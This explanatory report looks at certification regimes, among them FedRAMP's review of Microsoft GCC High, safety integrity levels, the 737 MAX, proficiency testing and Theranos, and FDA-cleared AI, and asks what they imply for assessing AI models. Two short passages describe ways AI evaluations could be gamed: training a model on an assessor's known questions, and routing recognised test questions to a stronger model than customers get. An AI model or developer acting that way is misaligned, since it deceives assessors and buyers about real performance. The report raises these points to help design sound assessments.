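According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Microsoft's assessor Coalfire and its successor, Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because it knew that assessors might hesitate to criticise the companies that paid them. A later ProPublica article on lessons for AI reports that, by the same reviewer's account, both firms still recommended the product.

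Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos said that it stood by its assessment, that it would never approve a product it could not fully examine, and that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Kratos also rejected the description of its talks with FedRAMP as "backchanneling". GSA said that an assessor should record such problems as formal findings, and that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their obligations. However, experiments with other kinds of auditors suggest that it matters who pays.

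In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but they still didn't have the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department, and that because FedRAMP had approved the assessors, it should take up any complaint with them. The department's chief information officer supported him. FedRAMP did put Kratos under a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed. But recognising a firm as competent does not oblige anyone to accept a conclusion that the firm lacked the evidence for.

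A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team managed to examine two of the many services in GCC High, Exchange Online and Teams, and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. Microsoft says it never received the team's criticism and has met the conditions. ProPublica reports no break-in resulting from these gaps, so GCC High may be secure, but the reviewers complained that they could not tell.

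They said their decision was partly due to the number of agencies already using the product. Refusing it in 2020 would mainly have affected the Justice Department. By 2024 other agencies had adopted it, and Microsoft had sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing, so a refusal would have disrupted all of them. When customers adopt a product before its review is complete, each new customer makes it harder for the reviewer to refuse it, regardless of the evidence.

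The redesign removes some of this pressure, since companies can now apply directly to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor. But under the 2026 rules, Class D, which is meant for services like GCC High, still requires an agency to approve the service first. FedRAMP plans to extend 20x to Class D in 2027. The same pressure could arise with AI chat services at any class. ProPublica notes that federal agreements offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents, and warns that cheap introductory offers can leave customers dependent on a supplier. The fast track's test of demand also favours products that agencies are already eager to use.

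The case also exposed a disagreement about FedRAMP's purpose. A 2024 White House memorandum required it to be able to "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud companies. GSA now says the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. By that standard, the GCC High certificate was defensible, because agencies received the package along with a warning. But ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees, and former employees call it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replies that the programme now has stronger oversight.

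Information that a company supplies can also be incomplete without reviewers noticing. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to service the department's cloud systems, despite a departmental rule that only US citizens may help maintain them. Microsoft used the same arrangement in GCC High, which had already passed an outside assessment, the department's own evaluation and FedRAMP's review. The company acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, though it says it had told officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

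A certificate can therefore show that a company supplied the required information without showing that its service has the property the buyer cares about. A scheme for AI models could likewise certify only that a developer had reported its error rate in the proper format, leaving each buyer to find out whether the figure was true and low enough for their work.

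## How do safety integrity levels put a number on reliability?

Engineers who build protective equipment for factories and railways first decide how often the equipment may fail, then design and check it against that figure. They express this limit as a safety integrity level (SIL), defined in IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electrical and computerised safety equipment. A safety function at SIL 2, the second-lowest level, should fail fewer than 1 in 100 of the times it has to act. Common Criteria and FedRAMP certificates contain no such figure, and FedRAMP leaves each agency to decide whether a service is good enough.

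For hardware, engineers can calculate the figure from records of how often parts break. They have no comparable calculation for software, so the standard prescribes how to write it. Specialists have long disagreed about whether following those methods justifies the figure.

### From a hazard to a level

Setting a safety integrity level begins with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how often, and how much harm it would do. Suppose analysts at a chemical plant find that the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously about once every 10 years, and that the plant can tolerate a burst tank no more than once every 2,000 years. The plant's safeguards must then stop at least 199 of every 200 dangerous rises.

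That task is a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". For the tank, the function might be to close the inlet valve within two seconds whenever the pressure passes 10 bar, and the safe state is a closed valve. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, a set of Norwegian teaching slides, add that the specification should cover faults such as a loss of power. They also warn that highly reliable components don't help if nobody has specified the function.

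The required risk reduction is the rate of dangerous events divided by the tolerable rate of accidents. For the tank, that is 0.1 a year divided by 0.0005 a year, or 200. The function may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 200. This is an average probability of failure of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour | Typical use |
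|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Shutting down an industrial process |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Shutting down an industrial process |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Sealing off an oil well |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Railway signalling |

Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for functions that rarely have to act. Railway signalling runs continuously, so they measure its dangerous failures per hour. The SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour is an average of one in about 11,000 years of continuous running.

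A SIL applies to the whole function, from the pressure sensor through the controller to the valve. A manufacturer may advertise a "SIL 2" sensor, but its certificate can only mean that the sensor is suitable for functions up to that level. Lundteigen and Rausand also distinguish between the SIL the hazard analysis requires, the SIL engineers claim after design and testing, and the SIL the equipment achieves in service. An assessor who certifies new equipment can confirm only the claimed SIL, because there are no service records yet.

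### Calculating hardware failures

A shut-off valve can jam without anyone noticing, because it seldom has to move. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and staff discover it only when they next test the valve. Let λ be the number of such failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. The chance that the valve has jammed grows almost steadily from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so it averages about λT/2.

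For a valve with 2×10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures an hour and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), this gives

λT/2 = (2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.0088.

If we ignore the sensor and controller, the function falls within SIL 2. But its failure probability of 0.0088 reduces risk by a factor of only about 114, and the tank needs a factor of 200. A buyer who asked only for "SIL 2" could therefore get a function that fails too often. Testing the valve every six months would halve the probability to 0.0044, which is low enough.

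The standard's full formula also counts repair time, which makes little difference here. Backup parts matter more, but their benefit is limited because one fault can disable several parts at once. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, works through a system with two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. On the group's data, one valve alone would fail on about 0.9% of demands. If the valves failed independently, both would fail on only about 0.01% of demands. But the group assumes that 10% of faults disable both valves at once, which raises the figure to about 0.1%.

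Risk reduction also depends on how well the yearly tests find faults. With perfect tests, the group's whole system would reduce risk by a factor of 717. The group then assumed that tests would reveal 90% of the hidden faults in the sensors, 98% of those in the controller and 85% of those in the valves. The valve test, for example, did not check for internal leaks, which account for 15% of valve failures. Faults that the tests miss remain until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition, so the factor falls to 295. Both results are within SIL 2, although the system would let through more than twice as many accidents with the imperfect tests.

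An assessor can challenge every input to the calculation, such as the source of the failure rate or the share of faults that a test finds, and work out how much a different value would change the result.

### Why software gets no failure rate

Software does not wear out, but it can contain systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification, design or code that produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a programming mistake makes the tank's controller ignore the sensor for one minute after its clock resets. Every controller with the same program will do this at every reset. A backup controller with the same program and the same clock would fail in the same minute, and the yearly test would miss the fault unless it fell within that minute.

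Hardware can also have systematic faults, such as a valve that is too small for the pipe. But ISO/IEC notes that when safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers worried mainly about random breakdowns. Their attention shifted to mistakes in design and development as software took over more of these functions.

For systematic faults, IEC 61508 lists techniques for specifying, writing and testing software rather than assigning a probability, and it recommends a more demanding set at higher levels. The techniques include mathematical specifications, restricted programming languages and automated analysis of the code. A company that develops a component this way can claim a "systematic capability" for it. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020), a mailing-list post by a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, explains that a component can serve in a SIL 3 function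 with a systematic capability of 3 but not with one of 2. The grade is "non-numerical" in that it does not represent a failure rate.

A company has to satisfy both the hardware calculation and the rules on systematic faults before it can claim a SIL. But the failure probability given for the finished function comes only from the hardware calculation.

### Do the methods support the number?

Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, objected that the standard defines software SILs as rates of dangerous failure but specifies only methods for achieving them. He saw "no demonstrated connection" between the methods and the rates and called the situation "disastrous".

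Some companies can show that they write unusually good software. Ladkin cites Praxis, a British firm that had measured its own work for decades. Its code had up to 100 times fewer errors than the one to three per thousand lines that he gives as typical of safety-critical code. But Praxis also had a particular culture and long-serving staff, and Ladkin knew of no reliable figures that depended on methods alone, so another firm could use the same methods and get worse results. Errors per thousand lines are also a poor guide to failures per hour, because one mistake in code that runs every second can do more damage than 50 in code that hardly ever runs.

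The British software engineer Martyn Thomas complained in the 2020 exchange that IEC 61508 ignores the chance that a hardware design is wrong. Ladkin replied that the omission was deliberate and applied to software too. He thought the general idea behind systematic capability was "sort of right". He would put more trust in a program written in SPARK, a language designed for mathematical proof, and translated with verified tools than in code from "some random C shop". But he objected that the standard's checklists cover whether a developer used formal methods, not how or for what purpose. Felix Redmill, a safety consultant, had similarly argued in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000) that following the methods for a level does not prove that a system fails as rarely as the level's figure suggests.

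Lundteigen and Rausand defend the prescribed methods, arguing that a failure target alone would be inadequate for equipment that relies heavily on software, because the calculations mainly cover hardware. A company could calculate that it meets the target while neglecting its code. In their view, the rules that come with a SIL keep the effect of other kinds of failure negligible.

This is a good reason to require the methods, but it does not show that they achieve a particular failure rate. EN 50128, a European railway standard, prescribes the same software methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the permitted failure rate for SIL 4 is ten times lower. The methods alone therefore cannot explain why a SIL 4 system should fail less often.

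Ladkin proposed that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that their requirements are consistent, that the design meets them, and that the code meets the design, down to the instructions the machine executes. He also proposed changing the software levels so that testers could confirm them. The strictest testable level would allow about 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the highest rate that SIL 1 allows today, because confirming a rate ten times lower would take centuries of failure-free testing.

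The prescribed methods very probably prevent mistakes, so a buyer is better off with them. But for software, the number attached to a SIL is a target that experts expect the methods to meet, and only experience can show whether the experts are right.

### Railway signalling in service

In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019), a retired railway engineer, estimated how often SIL 4 signalling equipment had failed unsafely, whether through worn parts or faulty design.

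He first added up the equipment's running hours, mainly from manufacturers' data sheets and industry statistics. Control units on board trains had run for 3×10⁸ hours. Four makes of interlocking, the equipment that stops signals from sending trains into each other's path, had run for 4.1×10⁸ hours. The total was 7.1×10⁸ hours, or about 81,000 years.

Short knew of no accident in that time that an unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling had caused. A record of zero does not mean that the risk is zero, so he calculated as if there had been one accident:

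1 / (7.1×10⁸) ≈ 1.4×10⁻⁹ accidents an hour.

That looks like SIL 4 performance, but the SIL 4 limit applies to unsafe failures, most of which do not cause accidents. If a signal wrongly shows green, there may be no other train nearby, or the driver may see the danger and brake. Railway companies publish almost nothing about such failures, so Short used a ratio from a different kind of event. When trains in Britain passed red signals between 1992 and 2001, there was one accident for about every 500 potentially dangerous cases. He took 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident as a plausible range for signalling, which gave an estimate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures an hour, the band for SIL 2.

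However, Short's data left out much of the equipment in use. He doubled the interlocking hours and assumed that each interlocking came with 25 remote control units and 25 axle counters, which detect trains by counting wheels. The estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸ an hour, which he described as the boundary of SIL 4, though the unrounded figure of 1.2×10⁻⁸ is just inside SIL 3. He called this result a conjecture that needed more data.

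The main estimate is uncertain in both directions. The assumed accident and the missing equipment push it upwards, but it could also be too low, because the ratio for red signals may not hold for faulty signalling and unseen intermittent faults leave no record. Short had first-hand accounts of two or three unsafe failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service. He also had to guess the number of interlockings of one make from the number of signals they controlled. Some of the equipment was older than the standards, though he argued that good engineers were already doing what the standards later set out.

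The study therefore does not show whether SIL 4 signalling meets its target. The accident record is excellent, and the railway industry probably has the failure records to settle the question but keeps them private. Short mentions one analysis of American aviation records that suggested fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures an hour for some critical aircraft software, and adds that such studies are hard to find.

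### The Boeing 737 MAX

A hazard analysis determines how rigorous the later work has to be, so if the analysts underrate a danger, developers can follow every rule for their level and still do too little. Aviation has a comparable system of design assurance levels, which run from A, the strictest, to E. A function needs level A if its failure would be "catastrophic", level B if it would be "hazardous", and level C if it would be "major".

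Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It checked this in a simulator by reproducing the nose-down movement, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause it. That failure would also have set off several other warnings.

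In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each of two flights made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, concluded in its 2019 report on the first crash that a more severe rating should have led Boeing to avoid relying on a single sensor. MCAS responded to the false readings as Boeing had designed it to, so more careful programming to the same specification would not have prevented the crashes.

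### Machine learning in safety functions

A hazard analysis can set a required SIL whether the function uses an ordinary program or a model that has learned from data. Developers have difficulty showing that the learned model meets the required level.

In conventional development, engineers divide the requirements into smaller ones, write a component for each, and check every step. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the April 2026 draft of an amendment to the European railway software standard, explains why machine learning does not fit this pattern. A trained model's behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers cannot trace each requirement to a component of the model. The data probably leave out some situations the model will meet, so it is hard to show how much of its behaviour the tests have covered. ISO/IEC adds that if the developer keeps training the model after testing,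 its behaviour moves away from what the testers examined.

ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that the mature safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will have to fill the gap with other kinds of safety argument. Three documents are meant to help them.

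TR 5469 came first, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing safety standards can apply to it, and considers how much the AI influences safety in each use. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. But it is purely informative, so a developer cannot comply with it as they would with IEC 61508.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, doubts that TR 5469 describes AI systems broadly enough. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. That description does not fit NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter, in which a neural network helped to work out the commands that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The paper excludes large language models. Ladkin adds that assessors could in theory evaluate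 a "black box" model statistically, but that specialists dispute using such methods for safety software.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, praise it for treating AI as a distinct problem instead of patching a conventional approach. The certification company exida (2025) lists the kinds of evidence now needed for AI, such as evidence that the training data cover all the conditions in which the system will operate and that people use the model only in situations that match those data.

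The third document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the general guidance into requirements for industry. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The series was still a draft that June, when Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026) advertised a briefing by a member of the group writing it. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, engineers should use the requirements alongside existing safety standards.

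The group has also had to consider functions that reduce risk by less than SIL 1 requires. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, reports in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that some people want only light rules for these functions. He would still ask developers for managed requirements and solid proof that the concept works, because he has seen people "put some data into a system and cheer" when it behaves well. He expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use it.

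Neither of the two published documents, TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, lets an assessor give a learned model its own SIL. TR 5469 has no requirements for a model to meet, and ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which derives its levels from the hazards of a particular vehicle function. The railway draft also ties the level to the function. If a learned model performs a SIL 2 function, the complete software has to reach the integrity SIL 2 requires, but the draft adds no new technical requirements for showing that it does. The aviation industry was planning to publish its own AI document, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI* (2026).

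A general-purpose model has no single safe state, which is a problem even before anyone tries to measure its failures. When a pharmacist asks a model about a dose, the closest equivalent to closing the tank's valve is declining to answer. That is safe if the pharmacist has time to look the dose up elsewhere, but it could be fatal if a patient needs an antidote within minutes. An assessor could calculate a required failure rate for either situation, but would first have to know which one the certificate covers.

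## Which existing schemes already certify correct outputs?

Before certifying ballot scanners, encryption software and fingerprint readers, assessors supply inputs and compare the outputs with reference answers. They refuse a certificate if too many outputs are wrong. US clinical laboratories undergo a similar check several times a year, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews comparable evidence for AI that diagnoses disease.

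| Scheme | Input | Reference answer | Sample | Tolerance | Who tests, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting equipment | Marked ballots | The marks the laboratory put on them | At least 10 million ballot positions | No errors | Accredited laboratory, for each new system |
| Encryption algorithms | Messages and numbers from a NIST server | The exact result the algorithm defines | Set by the server to suit the software | No errors | Accredited laboratory, for each implementation |
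| Biometric components | Fingerprints, faces, eyes or voices | Who each person really is | At least 25 or 245 subjects | 1% or 0.01% false acceptance, 7% or 5% false rejection | Accredited laboratory, at first and after some changes |
| Clinical laboratories | Blood and other specimens | Agreement among laboratories | Usually five specimens a round | For glucose, 8% or 6 mg/dL | The laboratory itself, usually three times a year |
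| Diagnostic AI (a retina test) | Photographs of the eye | Grading by a specialist centre | 819 patients | Targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | The developer, before sale, with FDA review |

### Ballots and ciphers

A laboratory that tests a ballot scanner knows the right totals because it prepared the ballots. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) accredits the laboratories and certifies the equipment. The EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* are optional unless state law requires them. Every new system submitted for certification since November 2023 has had to meet version 2.0, but machines certified under older versions can stay in use.

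Laboratories count errors per ballot position, meaning any oval or box a voter could fill in. The 2005 guidelines set a target of one error in 10 million positions. A scanner passed once it had read 1,549,703 positions without an error, and failed if it made an error in the first 26,997. If its first error came later, it could still pass by reaching 3,126,404 positions without another. Under these rules, a scanner that meets the target has roughly a 5% chance of failing, and one that makes an error every 500,000 positions has roughly a 5% chance of passing.

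Version 2.0 instead requires the scanner to read at least 10 million positions with no errors. If errors are independent, a scanner that averages one error in 10 million positions would fail this test about 63% of the time. To be confident of passing, manufacturers therefore need scanners that are considerably more accurate than the old target.

Some ballots don't make the voter's intention clear. A voter may circle a name instead of filling in the oval, or a fold may cross the oval and look like a mark. The EAC's *VVSG 2.0 Test Assertions*, which break the guidelines into points that a laboratory can check, cover folds, stray marks and ambiguous marks. A scanner that follows these rules is correct by the standard, even if a person would have read the same ballot differently. Many states also check some paper ballots by hand after an election.

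Encryption software can be checked against a definite right answer. The algorithm SHA-256, for example, turns any message into a fingerprint of fixed length. The fingerprint of "abc" begins with ba7816bf, and software that produces anything else is wrong. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* tests such software with an automated server. A laboratory tells the server what the software supports, such as the message lengths it accepts. The server sends suitable inputs, the laboratory runs the software on them, and the server checks the outputs.

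Only accredited laboratories can use the server that issues results for certification, but NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS* describes a demonstration version where developers can practise. Practising does little harm here, because the surest way to produce the right outputs is to implement the algorithm correctly. However, an AI developer that practised on an assessor's questions might teach its model only those answers.

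NIST never receives the software, so it has to trust the laboratory to run the inputs through the right product. Correct outputs also do not make a product secure. The Infineon chips affected by EUCLEAK produced valid signatures, so testing only their outputs would not have revealed the flaw.

### Fingerprints and faces

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords, certifies the biometric components of phones and other devices. A component can err by accepting a stranger or rejecting the owner. The testing laboratory can count both errors because it recruits the test subjects and knows who they are.

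FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out two tests for biometric systems. The smaller test needs at least 25 subjects and allows up to 1% false acceptance and 7% false rejection. The larger test needs at least 245 subjects and allows up to 0.01% false acceptance and 5% false rejection. For fingerprints, up to four fingers from one person count as separate subjects, so 123 people can be enough for the larger test.

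To allow for chance results in testing, FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the error rate to be below the limit. A component can therefore fail even if its measured error rate is below the limit. The laboratory compares each subject's scan with other subjects' stored records, and 245 subjects make 29,890 pairs. If no pair matches falsely, FIDO calculates the upper bound as 1.61/29,890, or about 0.005%, which is half the limit.

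If some pairs do match, the laboratory has to allow for a few unusual people having caused most of the errors. A program draws a new group at random from the original subjects, recalculates the error rate, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, FIDO found that a component could make about 23 false matches and still meet the limit at 80% confidence, but only 17 at 95%, a more common choice in research. At 80% confidence, a component whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has up to about a one in five chance of passing.

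False acceptance here means accepting a stranger who presents their own finger or face without trying to deceive the device. A separate test uses 14 kinds of fake. At the lower of FIDO's two levels, a component may accept up to 15% of attempts with each kind, and at the higher level up to 7%. A component can therefore be certified at 0.01% false acceptance for ordinary strangers and still accept one fake in seven. Both figures can be accurate because they describe different use profiles.

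An average can also hide differences between groups of users. FIDO offers an optional check that the false rejection rate is below 6% in each of several groups defined by age, gender and skin tone. Components can receive the ordinary certificate without this check.

Companies that choose the smaller test must also submit their own data to support a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 10,000. FIDO Alliance (2024) tells laboratories to treat such claims as "checklist items" and does not expect a comprehensive analysis. A rate of 1 in 10,000 shown next to a FIDO certificate may therefore be the company's own figure.

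The certificate lists the version and the test environment. After a major software change that affects matching, the laboratory must test the component again. It can reuse the scans from the first test only if the company has not received them. AI assessors would need a similar rule, since a company that has the test data can adjust its product to fit that data.

### Blood tests

Clinical laboratories do not know in advance what the correct result for a patient's blood test is, so the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require US laboratories to take part in proficiency testing for many of their tests. According to New York State's Wadsworth Center, an outside programme sends the laboratory specimens with unknown contents, usually three times a year, and the laboratory tests them and reports its results for grading. The accreditation organisation ACHC gives 1 January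 2025 as the deadline for implementing the latest rules.

eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a continuously updated online copy of these rules, requires at least five specimens a round for most tests. To find the reference answer, the programme looks for agreement among at least 80% of 10 or more referee laboratories, or among at least 80% of all participants. It can leave a specimen ungraded only after trying both methods. Agreement is good evidence but not proof, because a mistake that most laboratories share would become the reference answer.

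The tolerance depends on what the laboratory is measuring. A glucose result must be within 8% or 6 mg/dL of the target, whichever is larger. If the target is 60 mg/dL, any result from 54 to 66 is acceptable, and if it is 200, any result from 184 to 216 is. For bacteria, the programme also deducts credit for naming organisms that are not there, so a laboratory that correctly names the only organism in a specimen but adds a second scores 50%. Assessors could score an AI model's reply the same way when it gives the right diagnosis and then adds a wrong one.

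A laboratory usually needs to get four out of five specimens right (80%) to pass a round. The American Proficiency Institute's *2025 CLIA Changes* notes that most blood-group tests require all five, presumably because a mismatched transfusion can kill. A laboratory that skips a round scores zero. According to the eCFR, failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful performance".

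Because a round has only five specimens and requires four correct results, a laboratory that gets 30% of specimens wrong still has a 53% chance of passing if errors are independent. Its chance of failing at least two of the three rounds in a year is only about 46%. Proficiency testing can catch very bad laboratories, but regulators need other evidence to find moderately bad ones.

### Theranos

Laboratories know which specimens are proficiency tests, but not what those specimens contain. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require laboratories to test them "in the same manner as patients' specimens". Chan Robles' *42 C.F.R. Subpart I* requires both the person who does the testing and the laboratory's director to sign a statement that this happened, so the scheme depends partly on their honesty.

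Theranos, a Californian company, promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It held a CLIA certificate and began selling tests to the public in 2013. It ran some of them on a machine it designed, the Edison, and the rest on other manufacturers' equipment.

In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Theranos staff had run some proficiency specimens on both the company's Edison machine and other companies' machines in early 2014. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker for prostate cancer. According to former employees, the company's president then told staff to stop testing proficiency specimens on the Edison and to report only the results from the other machines. Theranos denied breaking the rules. If the employees were right, its proficiency scores reflected the accuracy of other companies' machines,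 while some patients received results from the Edison.

A routine inspection did not reveal the problem either. Carreyrou wrote in his book *Bad Blood* (2018) that an inspector who visited in December 2013 saw only the part of the laboratory with conventional machines.

Employees complained first, Tyler Shultz to New York State officials in 2014 and Erika Cheung to the federal agency that runs CLIA in September 2015. Federal inspectors examined the laboratory that autumn and read its quality-control records, which laboratories make by regularly measuring material whose contents they already know. In October 2014, 29% of the checks on Edison machines had given results outside the acceptable range, so the company's own files had contained evidence of the problem for about a year.

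In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that deficiencies in its blood-cell and clotting tests put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The company later voided two years of Edison results, and the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate in July. Proficiency testing and routine inspection had failed to expose the machine's errors. Staff complaints led to a closer inspection, and the laboratory's internal records then proved the errors.

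An AI company could do something similar by recognising an assessor's questions and sending them to a better model than the one its customers use. Asking more test questions would not solve this. The assessor would need to confirm that the same model, with the same settings, answers both the test questions and customers' questions.

### AI that diagnoses one disease

The FDA lists more than 1,500 AI-enabled medical devices, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*. One of them, LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency authorised. It examines retinal photographs of people with diabetes and reports whether they have more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness.

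Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. A specialist centre provided the reference answers by grading more detailed images of the same patients' eyes. The system found 173 of the 198 patients who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the trial's targets. However, with only 198 patients who had the disease, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target.

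The system gave no result for about 4% of patients because their photographs were not good enough. Neither rate includes those patients, so a clinic with worse photographs could find the system less useful even if both rates stayed the same.

Patients who test positive usually want to know how likely they are to have the disease, which they can't work out from the test's sensitivity and specificity alone. In the trial, where about a quarter of the patients had the disease, 73% of positive results were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 48% would be right in a clinic where 10% of patients have it.

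For a device like this, the developer runs the trial and the FDA reviews the evidence. No accredited laboratory repeats the test, and the device does not go on to face anything like the proficiency testing held three times a year. The FDA can agree in advance to some later changes to a device.

### Has the FDA authorised a general-purpose language model?

The FDA has cleared at least one device that reportedly uses general-purpose language models, but not for answering medical questions in general. The device, UpDoc, helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UpDoc's maker announced the clearance of what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists a clearance for UpDoc on 23 December 2025 and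 classifies the device as a drug-dose calculator.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, cautions in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the announcement may refer to a newer version. Innolitics cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but found no model named in the FDA's public record.

Even if UpDoc still uses such a model, the model probably does not choose the dose. The FDA says in its summary that clinicians set each patient's treatment plan, and it describes a "Conversation Service" separate from the "Clinical Service". Innolitics thinks the language model collects information from the patient and fixed rules calculate the insulin dose. The FDA cleared the device without clinical testing because it was similar enough to an older insulin calculator.

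The language model can still cause harm in this arrangement. If a patient reports a glucose level of 115 and the model records 150, the rules will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. But an assessor can test for this kind of mistake by comparing what the model recorded with what the patient said.

Two other products have not reached this stage. Innolitics reports that Limbic, a clinical AI company, sells a generative AI product called Unpacked under an FDA pilot that moves much of the evidence-gathering to after launch. The FDA has not authorised Unpacked. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. The breakthrough designation gives the model's maker closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but not permission to sell the model.

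The FDA has since asked for advice on how to evaluate such products. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions, not guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's view that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

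One alternative is to assess a model somewhat as medical authorities assess a doctor. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by the credentialing of clinicians. Doctors, like models, face questions that nobody can list in advance, yet medical boards license them based on examinations and supervised practice. This is a serious argument against requiring a complete list of inputs. But a medical licence does not state how often the doctor will be right. Examiners also know from long experience how people who pass their exams go on to perform, and they have much less such experience with AI models.

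### Conditions the five schemes share

All five schemes assess a narrow task, with an agreed reference answer, a describable range of inputs and an identifiable product or laboratory. A general-purpose model meets these conditions only in part:

- **Narrow task.** A ballot scanner only reads marks, but a general-purpose model may translate a contract and suggest a drug dose in the same conversation, and doing one well is weak evidence that it can do the other.
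- **Agreed reference answer.** Assessors can find one for many factual questions, but not for a request such as whether to accept a job offer.
- **Describable range of inputs.** NIST's server can generate messages of every length that a program supports, whereas nobody can list everything people will ask a model or say how often they will ask it.
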